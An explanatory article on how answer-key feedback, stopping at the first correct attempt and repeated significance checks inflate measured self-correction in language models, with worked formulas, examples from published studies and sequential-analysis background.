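# How Correctness Feedback and Stopping at the First Success Inflate Measured Self-Correction in Language Models

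## What does a self-correction test with several attempts measure?

In self-correction, a language model improves its own earlier answer during use, without any change to its weights, the numbers it learned in training. The survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) applies the term to any method in which a language model refines a response during use, with or without help from outside tools or knowledge.

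Researchers mostly test self-correction on questions whose answers they already hold. The model answers, gets one or more chances to revise, and the experimenters count the right answers at the end. If the count has gone up, it is tempting to conclude that the model found mistakes and repaired them. But a model with several attempts will often hit on a right answer sooner or later. If the experimenters end the attempts at that moment, the score rises whether or not the model recognised a single error. What the test measures therefore depends on the number of attempts and on how the experimenters used the answer key along the way. (For programs, the key is the set of tests that decides the score.)

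### Why a second try can turn out differently

At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) describes how the software then chooses a token at random, weighted by these probabilities, with a setting called temperature controlling how random the choice is. At temperature 0, the software always takes the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding. *M-GATE* (2026) points out that above 0, the answer can change wherever the model is less than certain. One different token early in a calculation can change the rest of it.

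In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured how much results vary between runs for coding agents, which are language models with software that lets them use tools. They ran each agent ten times on the same 500 software-repair tasks. One model, DeepSWE-preview, solved 34.4% of the tasks on an average run. Over five runs, it solved 52.9% of them at least once, but only 15.5% all five times. The agent received no information between runs. In another set-up, the same model's score still varied between 18.2% and 21.4% at temperature 0, because rounding and the batching of requests on the hardware vary slightly.

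The 52.9% is a pass@k score, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct (here k is 5). Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, used pass@k to evaluate Codex, an early code-writing model from OpenAI. Codex solved 28.8% of 164 programming problems with one sample per problem and 70.2% with 100. These averages combine problems of very different difficulty. On three problems printed in the paper, a single sample had a 0.9, a 0.17 and a 0.005 chance of passing. A few retries help most on the second of these, because one try nearly always solves the first and a few tries rarely solve the third.

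*Beyond Pass@k* (2026) stresses that the usual estimate of pass@k assumes independent samples. Revisions are not independent, because the model writes each one with an earlier answer in its prompt. So pass@k describes what repeated independent sampling would achieve, and a correction loop can do better or worse than that.

### The loop, and three uses of the answer key

In the standard self-correction loop, a model answers a question, critiques its answer and then revises it. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, ran this loop on arithmetic with three plain prompts. They gave the model the question, then told it to "Review your previous answer and find problems with your answer", and finally asked it for an improved answer based on those problems. Each further round repeats the critique and the revision, so one round takes three model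 calls and two rounds take five.

The wording of the critique prompt can bias the critic. The prompt just quoted implies that there are problems to find. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) has a more neutral version, which tells the critic not to assume that the answer is right or wrong, and to write "No errors found" if the reasoning is sound.

Huang and colleagues defined intrinsic self-correction as self-correction in which the model gets no outside information about whether or where its answer is wrong. Oracle feedback is a signal about correctness that experimenters compute from the answer key or the scoring tests. They can use this signal at three points in the self-correction procedure.

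The choice of which answers to revise can affect the measured gain from self-correction. In *Self-Reflection in LLM Agents*, Renze and Guven (2024) gave nine models 1,000 multiple-choice questions, marked the answers, and let the models retry only the questions they had got wrong. They then added the new right answers to the old score. They limited the retries to reduce cost, but this also meant that the score could not fall. As they mention in passing when they set up their significance test, the number of answers going from right to wrong "will always be zero".

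A test can also use the answer key to tell the model whether its previous answer was correct. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026) told models only "Your previous answer is incorrect" or "Your previous answer is correct". Placebo feedback, named by analogy with a pill that has no active substance, consists of only the failed attempt and a notice that it failed. Diagnostic feedback adds information about where or why the attempt failed, such as the input on which a program gave the wrong output.

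A test can also use the answer key to decide when to stop. Under a stop-on-success rule, the attempts on a task end as soon as one is judged correct. Huang and colleagues applied such a rule when they reproduced earlier work, and Kamoi and colleagues found it in the original experiments with RCI, an early self-correction method. Because only wrong answers are revised under this rule, a prompt that presupposes a mistake is always accurate. Attempts can also end without the key, as in one variant in *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026), which stops when the model repeats its answer.

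An example from Huang and colleagues shows how much the stopping rule can matter. They gave GPT-3.5 a question from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems: Terry eats two yogurts a day, and yogurts cost $5.00 for four, so how much does he spend in 30 days? The model calculated a daily cost of $2.50 and correctly answered $75. When asked to find problems with its answer, it reported a mistake it had not made. It then multiplied the *daily* cost by 15, the number of four-yogurt packs needed for 30 days, and got $37.50. It gave the same figure in response to the final prompt. A test that used the answer key to stop at the first correct answer would have kept the $75, but without the key the final answer is wrong.

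If the experimenters instead use the answer key to decide when to stop, they compare $75 with the stored answer, find a match and end the loop. The model never writes the mistaken critique, and the question counts as a success.

In a companion example, the review has the opposite effect and corrects a wrong answer. Christina has invited 16 friends and needs 0.75 gift bags per invited guest, because a quarter of the guests will not come. Each bag costs $2. The model first allowed for the absent guests twice and answered $18, but after the review it gave the right answer, $24. If the two questions are treated as a very small test, the first answers score one out of two. Unaided revision also scores one out of two, with a different question right. Under the stop-on-success rule, the score is two out of two, although the model is no better at telling a sound calculation from a faulty one.

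### What a gain can consist of

An improvement over the first answer can have at least five ingredients, and one test may mix them all.

The simplest thing a model gains from a retry is another draw. Blind resampling measures the effect of that draw by asking the original question again, with no mention of earlier attempts, and stopping under the same rule. Verma (2026) made this comparison in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, using 378 short programming tasks. A model with 1.5 billion parameters solved 56.6% of them at the first attempt. With up to eight retries, each showing it the failed program and the test output, it reached 68.8%. Blind resampling reached 74.9%, so the 12.2-point gain with feedback is not evidence that the feedback helped. *Falsification, Not Exposure* (2026) makes the general point that beating the previous answer does not show that a method beats a fresh one.

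The results for small models may not hold for larger ones. *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (2026) compared repair with independent sampling on four larger models, and repair did as well or better on the three stronger ones. However, repair ran at temperature 0 and the independent samples at 0.8, which may have affected the comparison.

Sampling more answers can raise accuracy even without an answer key. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) proposed self-consistency, a method that samples several independent answers and returns the most common one. With 40 samples, it raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B on GSM8K from 56.5% to 74.4%. Because the answers are independent, the model corrects nothing. Kamoi and colleagues therefore do not count self-consistency as self-correction, but recommend it as a baseline.

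The effect of protecting answers that are already right is easier to overlook. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) had 29 openly available models revise their answers without an answer key and counted the changes in both directions. The fix rate is the share of wrong answers that a further round makes right, and the break rate is the share of right answers that it makes wrong. On BoolQ, a set of 3,270 yes-or-no reading questions, Llama-3.1-70B had a fix rate of 35.0% and a break rate of 5.4%. Its accuracy still fell by 1.1 percentage points, because it had many more right answers to break than wrong ones to fix, and it broke 159 while fixing 122. If a key had shielded the right answers from revision, the same 122 fixes would have produced a gain of 3.7 points, with no difference in how the model handled its wrong answers.

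Telling the model that its answer was right has much the same effect. In the experiment by Tao and colleagues, models told this kept between 97% and 99.9% of their right answers. For the weaker models, keeping those answers accounted for much of the oracle's benefit.

Feedback can also raise scores by eliminating a wrong option. On a yes-or-no question, telling the model that "yes" is wrong reveals the answer. With four options, three remain, and a model that drops its first choice and guesses at random will be right a third of the time. Tao and colleagues used that rate as their baseline. Of the five models they tested, all released in 2024 or early 2025, only Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 clearly exceeded it. GPT-4o matched it, and the other two corrected only about 17% of the answers they were told were wrong, so they were not making full use of the elimination. Renze and Guven also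 tried telling models only that their answer was wrong, which raised the scores of all nine models. They left open whether the models took more care the second time or moved to their second most likely answer.

Showing a model where its answer fails can help much more than reporting only that it failed. In *Counterexamples as Feedback for Agent Self-Correction* (2026), a model solved 27 of 30 tasks within four turns when it received concrete cases that its answer had wrongly accepted or rejected. It solved 7 when it received only the number of failed hidden tests, 8 when it received a general request to correct itself, and 5 in a plain attempt without feedback. A gain like this reflects real skill in using information, but the information came from a checker outside the model.

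The remaining part is the model's own detection and repair of errors, which most readers will take "self-correction" to mean. Detection does not always lead to repair. On a four-option mathematics test, Tao and colleagues found that models revised their wrong answers roughly 3 to 21 times as often as their right ones, so they had some ability to detect errors, but their accuracy hardly changed. For four of the five models, the second pass was statistically indistinguishable from answering the question afresh, and for the fifth it was slightly worse.

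Some of the models Zhang tested improved without an answer key. Llama-3.1-8B gained 25.5 points on GSM8K, correcting 381 answers and breaking 44. This large gain didn't come from oracle feedback, but the model still had an extra attempt. Because it had started at 17.4%, a fresh attempt would probably have corrected some of its many wrong answers too.

### Using a model when nobody holds the key

This matters because users usually don't have answer keys. Huang and colleagues point out that someone who already has the correct answer has little reason to ask a language model for it. Kamoi and colleagues call set-ups that rely on correct answers unrealistic, but accept feedback from tools that a real user could run. For example, a programmer with a test suite can have a model produce candidates until one passes. This is guided search, which can be very useful, but its success depends partly on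 the tests.

Without a checker, the system needs another rule for choosing which answer the user gets. Zhang gives the example of a product that revises its answers automatically, with nobody comparing the two versions. A high break rate then does damage that a test that stops at the first success cannot reveal.

Chen and colleagues had already measured the difference in 2021. They gave the example of autocomplete in a code editor, which should offer only one suggestion and has no unit tests to choose it with. Codex-S, a version of Codex with further training, solved 37.7% of their problems with a single sample. With 100 samples per problem, it solved 77.5% when they used the tests to choose a sample, and 44.5% when they chose the one to which the model had assigned the highest average log-probability per token. The extra samples therefore added about 40 percentage points with the tests and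 about 7 without them.

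## How can the score rise when the model corrects nothing?

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 700 right. It then reviews every answer once, turning 15% of its wrong answers into right ones and 10% of its right answers into wrong ones. The review fixes 45 answers and breaks 70, so the model ends with 675 right. Now suppose the experimenters use the answer key to send back only the 300 wrong answers. The model again fixes 45, but it can't break any of the 700 right answers because it doesn't review them, so it ends with 745 right. Accuracy rises from 70% to 74.5% instead of falling to 67.5%, even though the model reviews answers the same way in both tests.

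### One round, with and without the key

Let a be the accuracy of the first answers, c the fix rate and e the break rate. The accuracy after one round is then:

- without the key: a(1 - e) + (1 - a)c
- with the key protecting right answers: a + (1 - a)c

In both lines, the first term is the share of answers that start right and stay right, and the second is the share that start wrong and get fixed. The lines differ by ae, which is 0.70 × 0.10, or 7 points, in the example. The score with the key can't fall below a, because (1 - a)c can't be negative. Even a model that revised its answers at random would show a gain with the key, as long as it sometimes turned a wrong answer into a right one.

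Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence v.s. Critique*, derived the equation for the unaided case and measured both rates for eleven models. They also tried three review prompts on Llama3-8B-Instruct, which got 71.0% of the GSM8K word problems right at first. One prompt simply asked the question again, one encouraged confidence in right answers, and one encouraged the model to look for errors. Putting their measured rates into the two equations gives these accuracies:

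| Review prompt | Fix rate | Break rate | Accuracy without the key | Accuracy with the key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask again | 44.9% | 8.3% | 78.1% | 84.0% |
| Confidence | 32.9% | 6.5% | 75.9% | 80.5% |
| Critique | 47.9% | 22.3% | 69.1% | 84.9% |

Of the three prompts, the critique prompt scores highest with the key and lowest without it, when it leaves the model below its starting score. The same reversal occurs on the other two datasets used to compare the prompts. On the yes-or-no questions of BoolQ, the critique prompt raises the model's score from 62.3% to 85.8% with the key but lowers it to 57.5% without it. A team that compared prompts by their scores with the key would therefore choose the one that performs worst in ordinary use.

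The inflation equals ae, so it disappears when a model breaks no right answers. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* has results for Claude Haiku 4.5 with and without broken answers. On multiple-choice questions from BBEH, a collection of hard reasoning tasks, unaided review lowered the model's accuracy from 35.0% to 34.5%. The model fixed 12.75% of all the questions and broke 13.25%, so it would have scored 47.75% on a test that protected right answers. On SAT problems, which involve finding true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula, the same model broke no answers and rose from 75.6% to 93.6%, so protection would have added nothing. Proposed SAT solutions are easy to check, which may explain why the models so rarely abandoned right ones.

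Newer models also change correct answers to wrong ones. *SIRIS* (2026) had thirteen models decide whether recommendations drawn from a faulty simulator still held, and then review their choices. GPT-5.6 Sol corrected 31 choices and introduced 10 errors. GPT-5.6 Terra corrected 17 and introduced 15, for a gain of one point.

Published totals often don't show how many wrong answers the model fixed and how many right answers it broke. *Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) works out what the totals imply for GPT-4 on 200 GSM8K problems in the experiments by Huang and colleagues. With the key, the number of right answers rose from 191 to 195. The model could not lose a right answer, so it must have fixed exactly four. Without the key, the number fell to 183 after one round, which could mean anything from no fixes and 8 breaks to 9 fixes and 17 breaks. The number of fixes can therefore be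 calculated from the totals of a keyed test, but the break rate cannot. For an unaided test, the totals give only the difference between fixes and breaks, unless the experimenters log each answer before and after.

So far the fix rate has been the same with and without the key, which may understate the key's effect. *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) splits each rate into two parts. To fix a wrong answer, the system must flag it and then repair it, so the fix rate is the chance of detection multiplied by the chance of repair. The break rate is the chance of a false alarm multiplied by the chance that the rewrite spoils a right answer. In the opening example, the fix rate of 15% could come from a model that detects 30% of its errors and repairs half of those. Using the key to send back every wrong answer and no right ones raises detection to 100% and lowers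 false alarms to zero. If the model still repaired half the answers it rewrote, accuracy would reach 85%, even though the model had become no better at finding errors.

### When an unaided round helps

Without the key, accuracy rises only if the gains outweigh the losses, that is, if (1 - a)c is greater than ae. Dividing both sides by (1 - a)e gives the condition

c/e > a/(1 - a).

In the opening example, c/e is 1.5 and a/(1 - a) is about 2.33, so the round lowers accuracy. The same two rates would have raised the accuracy of a model that started below 60%.

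The requirement becomes much stricter as models improve. Reitich points out that a/(1 - a) rises from 3 at 75% accuracy to 19 at 95%. At 95%, even a model that fixed every wrong answer would lose accuracy if it broke more than one in nineteen of its right ones. Yang and colleagues tested two models on GSM8K that both had a c/e ratio of about 7.5. GPT-3.5 Turbo fixed 33.8% of its wrong answers and broke 4.4% of its right ones, while GPT-4 Turbo fixed 23.9% and broke 3.2%. GPT-3.5 Turbo started at 81.3% accuracy, where the ratio has to exceed 4.3, and gained 2.7 points. GPT-4 Turbo started at 93.6%, where the ratio has to exceed 14.6, and lost 1.5 points.

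More rounds widen the gap between the two readings. If both rates in the opening example stay constant, unaided accuracy goes from 70% to 67.5%, 65.6% and 64.2% over three rounds. It approaches 60%, which is c/(c + e), the level at which fixes and breaks cancel out. With the key, the same behaviour gives 74.5%, 78.3% and 81.6%, and the score keeps climbing towards 100%. (In practice the climb slows, because the questions that remain wrong tend to be the harder ones.)

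Liu and Meng (2026), in *Self-Correction as Feedback Control*, turned the condition into a rule that a model should run another round of self-correction only when c/e exceeds a/(1 - a). They treated each answer as either correct or incorrect, with the fix and break rates as the probabilities of switching from one to the other. They then tested seven models on GSM8K, on MATH, which has harder math problems, and on StrategyQA, which has yes-or-no questions that take several steps of inference. Repeated self-correction raised the accuracy of o3-mini by 3.4 points and that of Claude Opus 4.6 by 0.6, and did not change that of o4-mini. The other four models, including GPT-5, lost accuracy. The three models that avoided a loss all had break rates below about 0.5%.

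That pattern alone could reflect some other difference between the models, so Liu and Meng also changed the break rate directly. A prompt that made GPT-4o-mini verify its answer first cut its break rate from 2% to zero and turned a loss of 6.2 points into a gain of 0.2. Models that were already below the boundary hardly changed. This is good evidence that broken answers caused the loss. But the gain is close to zero, and Liu and Meng conclude that real gains need a higher fix rate, which probably has to come from training.

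The 0.5% boundary is specific to the models and datasets tested. A model that starts at 95% accuracy and fixes 10% of its wrong answers breaks even when it breaks 0.53% of its right ones, which is close to that boundary. Llama3-8B-Instruct, which started at 71.0%, gained 7 points even though it broke 8.3% of its right answers.

Applying the rule also requires some questions with known answers to estimate a, c and e. The estimates may not carry over to other questions. Reitich measured both rates on arithmetic problems that one model solved again after seeing another model's solution, then used those rates to predict accuracy on new problems. The average error was 0.8 points when the new problems had the same mix of nesting depths as the original ones, and 7.1 points when they all had a single depth.

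### Blind retries and random guesses

The key can produce a gain even when there is no review at all. Suppose a model has probability p of solving a task, and each attempt is independent of the others. It fails k attempts in a row with probability (1 - p)^k, so the chance that at least one of them succeeds is

1 - (1 - p)^k.

A stop-on-success rule measures the chance that at least one attempt passes. For one of the Codex problems described earlier, a single sample had a 17% chance of passing. With five blind attempts, the chance of a recorded success rises to about 61%, even though the fifth attempt is no more likely to pass than the first.

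With two attempts the formula becomes 2p - p². Yang and colleagues use the same expression, with first-attempt accuracy in place of p, as the upper bound on unaided self-correction. If all tasks were equally hard, the score after one blind retry with the answer key would therefore equal that bound.

Huang and colleagues took the idea further in the first version of their paper, where they replaced the model's revisions with random guesses. They used CommonSenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions with five options each. The key still decided when to stop, but after each wrong answer the next one was a random pick from the options not yet tried. After the first wrong answer four options remain, so a guess is right a quarter of the time. After the second, three remain. If x is the accuracy before correction round k, the expected accuracy after it is

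x + (1 - x)/(5 - k).

(The paper describes k as the number of the previous round, starting from zero, but its published scores follow only if k is the number of the correction round itself.)

GPT-3.5 started at 75.8%. Guessing among the four remaining options adds 24.2/4, or 6.05 points, in the first round, which raises the score to 81.85%. In the second round, with three options left, it adds 18.15/3, also 6.05 points, for a score of 87.9%. GPT-4 started at 82.0%, and the same calculation gives 86.5% and then 91.0%. Each round recovers a quarter of the original errors, so two rounds recover half of them. The score must reach 100% in the fourth round, whatever the questions are about, because only the right option is left.

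Huang and colleagues gave the models up to two rounds of self-correction with the same stopping rule. GPT-3.5 reached 89.7%, 1.8 points above guessing. It fixed about 57% of its errors, where guessing would fix 50%, so its revisions did contain some information about the answers, but guessing would have produced most of its 13.9-point gain. GPT-4 reached 85.5%, well below the 91.0% from guessing. It got 36 of its 200 sampled questions wrong and fixed 7 of those errors, while guessing would fix 18 on average.

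The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, because the guesser never repeats a rejected option, whereas the models were asked to find problems with their answer and could decide to keep it. GPT-4's low score may therefore come from sticking to its first choice. But even a guesser that picks from all five options every time would fix 36% of the errors in two rounds. That would raise accuracy to 88.5% for GPT-4, still 3 points above the model's own score, and to 84.5% for GPT-3.5.

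In *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026), telling small models only that their answer was wrong and asking them to answer again raised their accuracy by an average of only 2.45%. Part of that gain came from incidental changes of answer on multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions.

The same logic applies to questions without answer options, even though there is no short list to guess from. Huang and colleagues imagine a program that answers arithmetic problems with a random number each time. If the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, each guess has a 0.1% chance of being right. If the program gets up to 1,000 guesses per problem and the answer key is used to stop each run at the first correct one, it would score about 63%.

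### Why failures look better the second time

This effect is closely related to regression to the mean. When a measurement varies by chance, the cases with the worst results tend to do better the next time, because their first results were partly due to bad luck. If someone with fluctuating back pain tries a remedy on the worst day, they will usually feel better soon afterwards, even if the remedy does nothing.

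A model's first wrong answer can be bad luck. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of solving each of 100 tasks. On average, it solves 60 and fails 40 on the first run. If it then attempts all 100 again from scratch, it will solve about 24 of the 40 it failed and fail about 24 of the 60 it solved, so the total stays at about 60. If an experimenter retries only the 40 failures, the success rate in that group rises from zero to about 60%, and the reported total rises to about 84. The 24 offsetting failures don't appear because nobody reruns the 60 tasks the model solved the first time.

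If only the tasks the model failed are selected for a second attempt, their score starts at zero, so it cannot fall, and on average it will rise if any of them has some chance of success. The stopping rule then makes each success permanent, because the model does not attempt a task again after solving it. In an ordinary case of regression to the mean, the record would include both a patient's improvement on Tuesday and any relapse on Wednesday, but a stop-on-success rule would end the record on Tuesday.

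Answering every question afresh fixes as many answers as it breaks, on average, even if some tasks are much harder than others. It therefore matches the threshold for a real gain without exceeding it. In the example, c is 0.6 and e is 0.4, so c/e is 1.5, which equals a/(1 - a). A review that only reaches the threshold does no better than answering afresh, and it may use more computation.

*What Does a Repair Agent Gain from Remembering Its Failure?* (2026) shows the size of the effect in current software work. An agent made 450 first attempts at fixing real Python bugs, six for each of 75 tasks. Of the 449 attempts with a usable result, 268 passed and 181 failed. Some of the failures came from tasks the agent had solved on another attempt. A plain retry fixed 54 of the 181 failures (29.8%). Adding those to the original successes would raise the score from 59.7% to 71.7%. The experiment instead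 used the plain retry as its baseline, so a method for learning from failure counted as helpful only if it fixed more than 54 of the 181.

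## What does sequential analysis say about stopping at the first success?

Sequential analysis is the branch of statistics for experiments whose length depends on their results. Abraham Wald and others developed it in the 1940s, at first for quality control, where an inspector wants to stop testing a batch of goods once the verdict is clear. The same mathematics applies to a self-correction test that ends at the first right answer. The inflation comes from the statistic that experimenters report afterwards, as stopping early does not make the attempts themselves more successful.

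### The success rate per attempt stays the same

Let N be the number of attempts on a task. N is a stopping time if the experimenter can always decide whether to stop using only the results so far. The rule "stop at the first success, or after five attempts" gives a stopping time, but "stop just before the next failure" doesn't, because the experimenter would have to know the next result in advance.

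Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, whatever happened on earlier ones, and let S be the number of successes in the N attempts. Wald's identity holds for any stopping time with a finite average:

E[S] = p × E[N],

where E stands for the average over many repetitions. Take p = 0.20 and a limit of five attempts. A run ends in a success 67.2% of the time and takes 3.36 attempts on average. Dividing 0.672 by 3.36 gives 0.20, the rate the model had all along.

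The optional stopping theorem is more general. It concerns martingales, which are running totals whose expected next value, given everything so far, equals their current value. A gambler's money in a fair game is the standard example. If M is a martingale and N is a stopping time with a fixed upper limit, then

E[M at time N] = E[M at the start].

A gambler can't make a fair game profitable by choosing when to leave. Suppose a gambler pays 20 cents before each attempt and receives a dollar if the model succeeds, which is fair when p = 0.20. If the gambler leaves after the first success or the fifth attempt, they finish ahead in 59% of games, break even in 8% and lose a full dollar in 33%. Over 1,000 games, the gains and losses each come to about $328. Scoring only whether each game included a success would give 67%, which leaves out what the gambler paid for the failures.

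The theorem also covers attempts whose chance of success changes, as it may when a model gets feedback. Let p₁, p₂, ... be the chance of success on each attempt, given everything that happened before it. The average number of successes then equals the average of p₁ + p₂ + ... + p_N. Feedback can add successes by raising these chances, but the stopping rule can't raise them.

### The last answer is the best of K

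Experimenters usually report the share of tasks whose last answer is right. Let K be the maximum number of attempts. If any of the K attempts would be right, the run ends at the first of them and the last answer is right. If none would be, the run ends at attempt K with a wrong answer. The last answer is therefore right exactly when the best of K attempts is right. This is true of every single run, whether or not the attempts are independent. (The attempts after the first success never take place, but they couldn't change the outcome.)

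With independent blind attempts, the score is pass@k with k = K. A label such as "accuracy after five rounds" can be misread as the accuracy of the fifth answer, which in the example would be 20%, against 67% under the stop-on-success rule. This is consistent with Wald's identity, which is about the total number of successes. The last attempt is not typical, because the process usually stops on a success.

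### Recovering the success rate from the attempt counts

A published test may list how many attempts each task took. It is tempting to work out a success rate for each task and average the results. A task solved on attempt N has one success in N attempts, so its rate is 1/N. If there is no limit on attempts, the average of 1/N is

p + p(1 - p)/2 + p(1 - p)²/3 + ... = -p ln p/(1 - p),

where ln is the natural logarithm. At p = 0.20 this is about 0.40, twice the true rate. The first two terms alone come to 0.28. A lucky first attempt counts as a rate of 100%, and an unlucky run of ten attempts still counts as 10%, so bad luck can't pull the average down as far as good luck pushes it up. The average number of attempts is five, but the average of 1/N is not one fifth.

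The biologist J. B. S. Haldane worked on the same kind of data for a different reason. *A Labour-saving Method of Sampling* (Haldane, 1945) gives the example of counting 1,000 blood cells to estimate how common one type is. For a common type, the result might be 20% with a standard error of 1.3 points, which is more precise than many purposes need. For a rare type, it might be 1% with a standard error of 0.31 points, which is too imprecise to rule out 2%. In inverse sampling, the researcher instead keeps counting until they have found a fixed number of the wanted cells.

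If the m-th success comes on attempt n, the obvious estimate m/n is slightly too high on average. Haldane (1945), in *On a method of estimating frequencies*, proved that the unbiased estimate, the one that is right on average, is

(m - 1)/(n - 1).

When the twentieth success comes on the hundredth attempt, the corrected estimate is 19.2% instead of 20%. Haldane's approximate variance gives a standard error of about 4 points, so the correction hardly matters. It matters much more when there are few successes. If the second success comes on the tenth attempt, the estimate falls from 20% to 11.1%.

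The formula needs at least two successes, as *Estimation of a probability in inverse binomial sampling* (2010) also states, but a self-correction test stops each task after one. For a single task run until its first success, the only unbiased estimate, meaning one that is right on average for every value of p, is 1 if the first attempt succeeds and 0 if it doesn't. This is ordinary first-attempt accuracy. Giving any credit for a success on a later attempt would push the average above p. If all the tasks have the same p, experimenters can get a better estimate by pooling them. Twenty tasks, each run to its first success, are then equivalent to one sequence with m = 20.

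Most tests also limit the number of attempts. If a model fails a task five times and the test ends there, the experimenters know only that N is greater than five. Statisticians call such an observation censored, and they have to decide how to count it. Suppose 1,000 tasks all have p = 0.20. The model solves about 672 of them within five attempts, using 1,723 attempts in total, and uses another 1,638 on the 328 it doesn't solve.

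- Dropping the unsolved tasks gives 672/1,723, or 39%.
- Treating them as solved on the fifth attempt gives 1,000/3,361, or 30%.
- Keeping their attempts but crediting no success gives 672/3,361, or 20%.

Only the last calculation recovers the true rate. Dividing pooled successes by pooled attempts therefore gives a sound estimate of p when the experimenters count every failed attempt, there are many tasks, and all the tasks have about the same chance of success on every attempt. If the chance changes between attempts, the pooled figure is an average over the attempts that took place. If some tasks are harder, they count for more in it because the model spends more attempts on them.

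### Easy and hard tasks together

Real test sets contain both easy and hard tasks, and this alone can make blind retries look like correction that becomes less effective with each attempt. Suppose a model faces 1,000 tasks. It has a 90% chance of solving each of 500 easy ones and a 10% chance of solving each of 500 hard ones. It retries its failures blindly, with up to three attempts per task.

| Attempt | Easy tasks left | Hard tasks left | Solved on this attempt | Success rate |
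|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 500 | 500 | 50% |
| 2 | 50 | 450 | 90 | 18% |
| 3 | 5 | 405 | 45 | 11% |

The total after three attempts is 635 tasks, or 63.5%. An experimenter could truthfully report that the model turned 18% of its wrong answers into right ones on the second attempt, but the model saw none of its wrong answers. Half of the 90 successes on that attempt came from easy tasks it had failed through bad luck, and the rest came from hard tasks it happened to get right this time.

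The last column shows the success rate for each attempt among tasks where all earlier attempts failed. The rate falls from 50% to 18% to 11%, even though the model's chance of solving any given task never changes. Most of the easy tasks are solved on the first attempt, so later attempts are nearly all on hard tasks, and the rate approaches 10%. Someone who saw the same figures in a test with feedback might conclude that the feedback helped at first and then stopped working.

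The success rate can fall even while feedback is becoming more useful. For example, the chance of solving an easy task might stay at 90% while feedback raises the chance on a hard task from 10% to 20% on the second attempt and 25% on the third. The model then solves 135 of the 500 remaining tasks on the second attempt and about 95 of the remaining 365 on the third. The success rate falls from 27% to 26% because the model solved nearly all the remaining easy tasks on the second attempt.

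A stop-on-success record can't show which explanation is right. The same 50%, 18% and 11% would appear if all 1,000 tasks were equally hard and the model got worse with each attempt. To tell the two explanations apart, experimenters need to run each task several times from scratch, including the tasks the model solved on the first attempt.

The repeated runs by Bjarnason and colleagues show how much real tasks can differ in difficulty. If DeepSWE-preview had had its average 34.4% chance of success on every repair task, it would have solved 87.9% of the tasks at least once in five runs and only 0.5% all five times. It actually solved 52.9% at least once and 15.5% all five times. In the Python repair experiment, such differences lowered the success rate from 59.7% on first attempts to 29.8% on plain retries of the failures.

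Uneven difficulty also limits the pooled estimate. In the example with easy and hard tasks, the model makes 1,910 attempts and succeeds 635 times, a pooled rate of 33.2%. Yet its average chance of solving a task on a single attempt is 50%, which is also its first-attempt accuracy. The pooled rate is a correct average over attempts, but it poorly describes how well the model does on a task picked at random. The formula 1 - (1 - p)^k overestimates success when p is the average chance of 50%. It predicts that three attempts will solve 87.5% of the tasks, but they solve only 63.5%.

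### A tester who keeps looking at the results

The stopping rule discussed so far applies to attempts on a single task. A tester can also stop the whole experiment at a favourable moment, for example by checking the average gain after every batch of questions and stopping once it is statistically significant. This separate problem can arise even when nobody tells the model whether its answers are right.

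A significance test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no real effect. Each further look at the data as they accumulate adds another chance of a false alarm. Armitage, McPherson and Rowe calculated in 1969 how much repeated looks increase the overall risk. *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* (Pocock, 1978) gives the figures for two equally good treatments: the chance of at least one false alarm is 14% with five looks, 19% with ten, 37% with 100 and 53% with 1,000. It approaches 100% as the number of looks increases without limit.

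Pocock's remedy is to fix the number of looks in advance and use a stricter threshold at each one. Five looks need a threshold of 1.58% to keep the overall false-positive risk at 5%, and ten need about 1.06%. Pocock applied this to a trial of two drug combinations for lymphoma, where the last of five analyses gave a p-value below 5% but not below 1.58%. He therefore called the apparent advantage of one combination "interesting but inconclusive". According to the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*, McPherson had reached almost the same threshold for ten looks in 1974 and wanted trial protocols to specify the number and timing of the looks.

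People who stop at the first success often don't think of it as cheating. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) cites a psychology experiment on "power posing" whose lead author later disavowed the result. The team had added participants in small batches and checked the effect as they went, which at the time "seemed like saving money". Language model evaluations are also expensive, and experimenters check them just as often. *Rank Confidence Sequences* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) simulated a leaderboard of six equally accurate models and examined it 200 times. Standard methods with a nominal error rate of 5% produced at least one false statement about the ranking in 30% to 51% of runs.

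Reporting the best round has a similar effect. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of answering each of 200 questions correctly, and it answers all of them afresh in each of five rounds. Its true accuracy stays at 70%, but the best of the five scores will average about 73.8%. A paper that presented the best round as the result of self-correction would be reporting a gain of almost 4 points that came from chance alone.

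Newer methods let testers look as often as they like. They rest on an inequality that Jean Ville proved in 1939. Let M be a gambler's money in a fair game, starting at one unit and never going below zero. Then, for any α between 0 and 1,

P(M ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α.

With α = 0.05, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 units. This follows from the optional stopping theorem. If a gambler who stops at 20 units got there more than 5% of the time, the average final amount would be more than 20 × 0.05, or the one unit the gambler started with, and the game wouldn't be fair.

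Khosravi and Huo use bets of this kind to compare two models on the same questions, and the method works just as well for comparing a model's first and revised answers. Before each question, the gambler stakes half of their current money on a fix. A fix multiplies the money by 1.5, a break multiplies it by 0.5, and any other result leaves it unchanged. If revision fixes no more answers than it breaks, the money can't grow on average. After 13 fixes and 3 breaks, one unit has become about 24. The tester can stop there and report a gain with at most a 5% risk of a false alarm, however many times they have checked the results.

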